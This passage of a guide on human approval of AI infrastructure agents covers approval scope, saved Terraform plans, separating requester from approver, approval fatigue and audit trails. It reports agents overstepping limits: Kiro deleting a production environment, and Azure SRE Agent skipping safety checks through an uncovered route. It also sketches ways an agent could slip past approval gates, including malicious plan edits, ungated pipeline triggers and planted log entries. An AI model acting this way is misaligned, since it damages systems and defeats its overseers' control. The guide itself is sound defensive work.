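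The shop can run its storage rule on NSYNC's edits as on any others, and the rule would reject this one. But it would accept an edit that recorded the nightly copy of customer records. To catch that, the shop could match each direct change in the activity record with an approved request, and keep unmatched changes out of the code until an engineer had looked at them.

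## Human approval of changes

Change approval requires an authorised person to accept a specific change before it takes effect. It can stop harmful changes that nobody foresaw. For example, a policy check accepts the nightly job that copies the shop's customer records into the receipts area, because the job breaks no rule, but an engineer who read the proposal would probably ask why support staff needed a second copy. Approval works only if the person sees what the change will do and has time to think about it.

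### What an approval has to cover

Suppose the shop's engineer on duty gets a message at 3 a.m. that the order service cannot save receipts, with a request to "restore its storage access", and replies "yes". That reply leaves open whether the deployment agent may grant access to one storage area or all of them, and whether it may do so again next week. A sound approval links five things, and the software that makes the change should check each of them.

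| What the approval names | Example in the shop | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| The exact change | Let the order service write to the receipts area | The engineer accepts the narrow repair and the agent makes the broad one |
| The target | The order service's role in the production account | The agent uses an approval for a test account in production |
| The requester | The management agent, for tonight's receipts fault | The engineer mistakes an agent's request for a colleague's |
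| The approver | The engineer on duty, by name | The requester approves its own request |
| A time limit | One use, within 30 minutes | The agent uses the approval days later, when the account has changed |

Some approval systems do not always include the details an approver needs. Requests in RunAgents, a product from a small vendor, list the agent, the tool and the user or service identity, but include the operation only "when available". Without the operation, an approver would have to judge the request by the agent's reputation instead of the proposed change. RunAgents' time-bound approvals expire automatically.

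Microsoft engineers who work on Azure SRE Agent argue that an approval should also cover the evidence for a change. They had told an agent to shut down virtual machines only after five safety checks. In one run, the logging service failed after the third check. The agent's memory contained a similar case in which a shutdown had been safe, and it went ahead. It also used a route that the approval policy did not cover, so nobody had a chance to notice the two missing checks.

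### Applying the change that was reviewed

A pipeline should apply the same plan that the engineer reviewed and the policy check tested. If it instead runs Terraform again from the start, a malicious agent could propose a harmless edit, wait for approval and then alter the file before the pipeline runs.

Terraform can avoid this by saving the plan to a file. When the pipeline applies that file, Terraform carries out the actions in it and does not work out new ones. The shop could build its approval around the file in four steps:

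1. The pipeline saves the plan and computes a fingerprint of it, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes.
2. Ordinary software turns the file into a readable list of changes for the engineer.
3. The engineer accepts the list, and the approval system stores the fingerprint with the engineer's name and the time.
4. Before applying the file, the pipeline computes the fingerprint again. It stops if the two differ or the time limit has passed.

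If someone edits the code after the approval, the pipeline should make a new plan and require approval again. Microsoft's Git-Ape, a tool for deploying Azure resources from GitHub, runs its planning workflow whenever someone opens or updates a pull request that changes a deployment template.

A saved plan can still go out of date. Terraform rejects the plan if its record of the resources has changed since the plan was made, but a direct call to the control plane does not change that record. If the deployment agent opens a firewall by direct call at 3:10, Terraform may apply a plan from 3:00 that was safe only with the firewall closed. A short time limit on saved plans reduces this risk. The plan file can also contain passwords in readable form, so the shop has to restrict who can open it.

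Direct calls have no plan file, so the approver needs to see the operation with all its inputs. AWS DevOps Agent pauses the tool call until the operator decides. According to AWS, that decision can include one identifier for the approval request, one for the paused call, and one that lets the service resume the right execution.

### Keeping the requester and the approver apart

Asking the person who proposed a change to approve it adds little, because they usually believe the change is right, and adds nothing if they are malicious.

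GitHub lets companies define environments, which are deployment targets such as testing or production. A company can require a named reviewer to approve each deployment to production, and can bar whoever triggered the deployment from approving it. If the company stores the production credentials in that environment, the workflow cannot read them until the reviewer approves the deployment.

GitHub can only compare the account that triggered a deployment with the account that approves it, however, and when an agent is involved, the account may not show who requested the deployment. According to Microsoft's *GitHub Connector*, Azure SRE Agent can connect to GitHub with an engineer's login or personal token, and GitHub then treats the agent's actions as the engineer's. If that engineer is also a reviewer and the token has broad enough permissions, the agent might be able to approve deployments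 that other people triggered. Giving the agent a separate account with no right to review prevents this. But an engineer who tells the agent to deploy something could then approve the deployment, because GitHub would record the agent as the one who triggered it. The organisation would have to forbid that separately.

Azure SRE Agent uses roles to separate requesting an action from approving it. Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions* gives an example in which an engineer with the Standard User role asks for a repair and a manager with the Administrator role approves it. Standard Users cannot approve anything, but Administrators can both chat with the agent and approve its actions, and Microsoft does not say that Administrators are barred from approving their own requests. Whoever creates the agent automatically becomes an administrator, so in a small team the same person may well request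 an action and approve it.

### The Cost Explorer disruption

In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, stopped working in one region in mainland China. The Financial Times reported the disruption in February 2026. Amazon disputes the newspaper's account of the cause, but neither describes an attack.

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a newspaper report in which four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which led to a 13-hour interruption. AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally have required. Several employees also described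 a second incident involving Amazon Q Developer, and a senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It describes the event as extremely limited, says it received no customer inquiries about it, and calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". According to The Decoder, Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default.

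Both accounts could be true, because the AI tool may have chosen to delete the environment and a badly configured role may have allowed it to. Amazon's default does not settle the dispute, because the engineer may have changed it or approved the deletion without realising what it would do.

Afterwards, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production. The Decoder finds this hard to reconcile with the claim that user error alone was to blame. But peer review is also a sensible response to user error, so the new requirement does not show what caused the incident. It suggests that Amazon thought one engineer's judgement was not enough to protect a production system, whether or not the engineer was using AI.

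### When the products ask

AWS DevOps Agent needs an operator's approval for every change, and AWS narrows the agent's credentials to the approved operation. However, AWS's examples of buttons an operator might choose include "Approve Broader" as well as "Approve Exact". AWS does not define the broader option there, but a tired operator might pick it to avoid further requests.

The agent also refuses some operations outright. According to the documentation that Takayama summarises, it explains why and, where possible, tells the operator how to make the change by hand. An operator who follows these instructions uses their own credentials, which may carry much broader permissions than the agent's. If the diagnosis came from a planted log entry, the refusal protects the shop only when the operator questions the instructions.

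Azure SRE Agent has two modes. In Review mode, it proposes an action and waits for an administrator to approve it. In Autonomous mode, it acts immediately and reports what it did. Microsoft's *Run Modes* lists different defaults from an earlier edition of the documentation.

| Setting | Earlier edition | Current edition |
|---|---|---|
| Default mode of the agent as a whole | Review | Review |
| Effect of that mode | The most autonomy any plan or task can have | Applies only where a plan or task has no mode of its own |
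| Default for incident response plans | Review | Autonomous |
| Default for scheduled tasks | Autonomous | Autonomous |

A customer who sees "Review" in the agent's settings could therefore wrongly assume that every production change will wait for a person. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents and security alerts, but a customer who wants to follow that advice has to change the default on each incident plan.

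The Author role cannot approve actions, but it can create and edit response plans, and Microsoft says that people set a plan's autonomy when they create or edit it. An Author may therefore be able to remove the need for approval altogether. Microsoft also says that a Standard User who creates a scheduled task through the programming interface cannot give it more autonomy than the agent's global mode, but this limit does not apply to later updates.

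Microsoft's engineers describe a stricter rule for production, where "every mutation requires human approval". This seems to conflict with the documented Autonomous mode, unless they are describing how Microsoft runs the agent on its own systems. The mode shown on each plan is the better guide for customers.

### Pipelines outside the approval gate

Even in Review mode, Azure SRE Agent shows approval buttons only for Azure infrastructure operations (commands in Azure's command-line tool, calls to Azure's resource manager and Kubernetes commands). It takes other actions, such as sending email, based on its reasoning and the instructions in its response plan.

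Starting an external pipeline appears to be one of these other actions. Microsoft says that the agent can trigger GitHub Actions workflows to start production deployments, and can also open and merge pull requests. It mentions approval policies only for a different GitHub connection, which uses MCP. Under Microsoft's rules for tool calls, a tool runs in either mode if no hook or policy covers it and the tool doesn't itself require approval. Microsoft does not say whether the workflow tool requires approval. Unless it does, an agent that must ask before restarting one server can, without approval, start a deployment that replaces all of them.

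GitHub may not stop the workflow either. According to GitHub's *Triggering a workflow*, if a workflow uses its built-in token to open a pull request, the resulting run waits for approval. If it uses the token to trigger another workflow directly, the run always starts. The same change may therefore need a person's approval or not, depending on how the run is triggered, although this rule does not apply directly to Azure SRE Agent, which uses other credentials.

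A policy that makes the agent ask before starting a workflow helps only in Review mode. Microsoft's *Managed connectors in Azure SRE Agent (preview)* describes another option, which lets a team require approval for particular actions taken through connections to outside services. Requiring approval in the protected environment on GitHub is the most dependable option, because it applies to every deployment to production, regardless of which agent or person started it.

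### How closely people read requests

The best recent figures on how people respond to agents' requests for approval come from programmers rather than cloud operators. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has traditionally asked before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this leads to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests.

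That figure alone does not prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if only 1% were harmful. A test with known dangerous commands is more informative. The software vendor Hyrax reports that in such a test by Anthropic, people stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic classifier stopped 937 of the same commands (89%), and its rate did not fall as sessions went on.

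Anthropic had an interest in the outcome because it used its data to justify letting the classifier decide by default. Cloud engineers may also be more careful with a production account than programmers are with a test command. But the fall after 50 requests suggests a risk for any company that puts one engineer in charge of a long queue.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of single requests. Hyrax infers that people read plans carefully but approve single requests without much reading. They may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring another design. A cloud engineer would probably judge a complete plan better than 20 separate commands, because the plan shows their combined effect. However, Microsoft's engineers point out that if people approve only the plan, everything the agent does afterwards goes unchecked. The shop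 can avoid this problem by using a saved Terraform plan, because the pipeline can then do only what the plan lists.

Besides the volume of requests, another difficulty is that the agent under suspicion often writes the summary that the approver reads. In an example from Microsoft, an alert arrives at 3:47 a.m. and Azure SRE Agent asks to restart an application. It gives three reasons: memory use has been climbing since 1:30, nobody has deployed anything recently, and a restart solved a similar problem in January. Those reasons are probably enough to approve a restart. If the shop's management agent used the same format to ask for broader storage access, its reasons would also be mostly true, but the engineer would not be told about the narrower repair.

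The shop can have ordinary software write the important part of the request. For the broad grant, it could compare the role before and after the change and put this at the top:

```
Order service
  can write to now:       product photographs
  could write to after:   product photographs, receipts,
                          customer records, backups
  service takes input from the public: yes
```

The engineer can see, without trusting either agent, that fixing a fault with receipts does not require access to customer records. The management agent's explanation can go underneath, labelled as written by an agent.

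### A week of requests at the shop

Suppose the shop's agents request 300 changes a week and an engineer spends five minutes on each. With n as the number of requests and m as the minutes per request, the weekly load is:

W = n × m ÷ 60 = 300 × 5 ÷ 60 = 25 hours

That is most of one engineer's working week, so the shop will be tempted to spend one minute on each request. Doing so takes five hours in total but leaves little time to compare each change with the account.

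The shop could instead ask for approval only of high-risk changes, such as those to permissions, firewalls, public access and logging. If they make up a tenth of requests, the engineer can spend 15 minutes on each and finish in 7.5 hours. To compare the two approaches, let H be the number of harmful requests, s the share of them that reach a person, and c the share of those that the person catches. The number stopped is:

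C = H × s × c

The table is based on three harmful requests a week and invented values of s and c. These values reflect an assumption that an engineer who sees 300 requests catches fewer of the harmful ones than one who sees 30.

| | Approve every change | Approve only high-risk changes |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that a person sees | 300 | 30 |
| Hours a week | 25 | 7.5 |
| Harmful requests that reach a person (s) | 100% | 70% |
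| Share of those the person catches (c) | 30% | 80% |
| Harmful changes stopped each week | 0.90 | 1.68 |
| Harmful changes that take effect | 2.10 | 1.32 |
| Harmful changes that no person saw | 0 | 0.90 |

With these numbers, reviewing a tenth of the changes stops nearly twice as many harmful ones as reviewing all of them. The advantage disappears if the share of harmful requests that reach the engineer falls to 37.5%, because catching 80% of those stops 30% of all harmful requests, the same as reviewing everything. An attacker who learns the sorting rules can lower that share by choosing changes that look routine.

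The 270 unreviewed changes would include restarting the order service every five minutes. They would also include Thursday's decision to save delivery lists in the public photograph area, because it changed no security setting. An engineer would have seen Monday's request to make that area public but could reasonably have approved it.

The shop can learn something about the rest by reviewing a random sample. Reviewing 14 of the 270 changes each week, at 15 minutes each, adds 3.5 hours and brings the weekly total to 11 hours. Any one harmful change has only about a 5% chance of being sampled, so the reviews are mainly useful for finding out over several months whether the sorting works.

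The agent that requests a change should not decide how risky it is. Microsoft's engineers are building a separate guard for Azure SRE Agent that scores each action by the operation, its target and whether the evidence is current and corroborated. Low-risk actions would go ahead, and the rest would wait for a person. The engineers call this the least settled part of their design. Microsoft's training material is more cautious. *Set autonomy boundaries and human control points* calls for an approval gate on every resource change that an agent starts in production, and on changes to secrets and pipeline settings. The shop could not follow that advice and leave 270 changes a week unreviewed unless most of them were outside production.

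Microsoft also suggests that customers start in Review mode, watch the agent's recommendations for two to four weeks, and switch to Autonomous mode for patterns that they always approve. This is reasonable for restarts. For riskier changes, approvers may have approved everything only because they had stopped reading, so customers should check what some of the approved changes did before they switch.

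### Repairs that cannot wait until morning

Every approval rule needs a provision for emergencies, because engineers will otherwise bypass it. A second approver may be asleep when the shop's website goes down, and the shop loses sales every hour it waits. The shop can approve narrow repairs for familiar faults in advance. It could let the engineer on duty approve other emergency changes alone, as long as any new access ends automatically after two hours and a colleague reviews the change the next working day.

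Only a person should be able to declare the emergency. An agent with that power could choose the weaker rule for its own request. Letting an alarm declare the emergency is no safer. In the attack that Pasquini and colleagues tested, an outsider's faulty requests set off the alarm that started the agent. If the alarm also started an Azure incident plan in its default Autonomous mode, and the agent had write permission, the outsider would have both caused the agent's diagnosis and let the agent act on it without human approval.

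The emergency rule should also depend on whether the shop can undo the change. Restarting a server at the wrong moment loses the shop a few minutes, so one engineer's approval is enough. Deleting an environment or opening access to the customer records may do permanent damage, and automatically expiring that access does not recover records that someone has already copied. Those changes should wait for a second person's approval, even at night.

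An approval request that nobody answers should expire. If the software approves unanswered requests after an hour, an attacker can get a change approved by sending the request while the engineers are asleep.

### What the records show afterwards

When something goes wrong, investigators have two main kinds of record. The cloud provider's audit log lists calls to the control plane, with the caller's identity, the operation and the time. The agent's journal records what happened before each call.

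Microsoft's *Audit Agent Actions* describes the journal that Azure SRE Agent keeps automatically. The journal records nine types of event, including every tool call with its input and result, every command sent through Azure's command-line tool, hand-offs between agents, and people's decisions to approve or reject an action. For each incident, it also records whether the agent was in Review or Autonomous mode. A shared identifier lets an engineer follow one request from the user's message to the agent's response.

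The cloud provider's log entry for the broad grant identifies the deployment agent, but not the management agent that requested the change or any engineer who approved it. With only this log, the shop cannot tell whether the grant resulted from an attack, a management agent pursuing its own aim or a mistake, so it would not know whether to change its log screening, shut down the management agent or only correct the permission.

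A more specific identity helps only in part. According to Microsoft, when Azure SRE Agent works in an AWS account, AWS's audit log can show a session name that identifies the agent, but the name stays the same across investigations. If the agent handles two incidents on one night, an engineer has to match calls to incidents by time. Microsoft also marks agents in the audit logs of Entra, its identity service. The mark can show that an agent initiated or performed an event, but not what the agent had read.

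The shop can link the records with a request number. The management agent's software would create the number, and the deployment agent's software would copy it into the approval, the plan and the name of the session in which the deployment agent makes the change. AWS lets the program that assumes a role choose this session name, which appears in the audit log. The models should not write the number, because a misled agent could attach an old approved number to a new request.

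The shop should also send the journals to storage that neither agent can change, and keep them at least as long as the cloud provider's log. Engineers should trust the tool results in a journal more than the reasons, because ordinary software records the results, while a model writes the reasons, which may be mistaken or deceptive. If a visitor had planted the log entry that recommended broader access, a tool result in the management agent's journal would contain its exact text and the time the agent read it. That text would be missing from the tool results if the agent had invented the entry.
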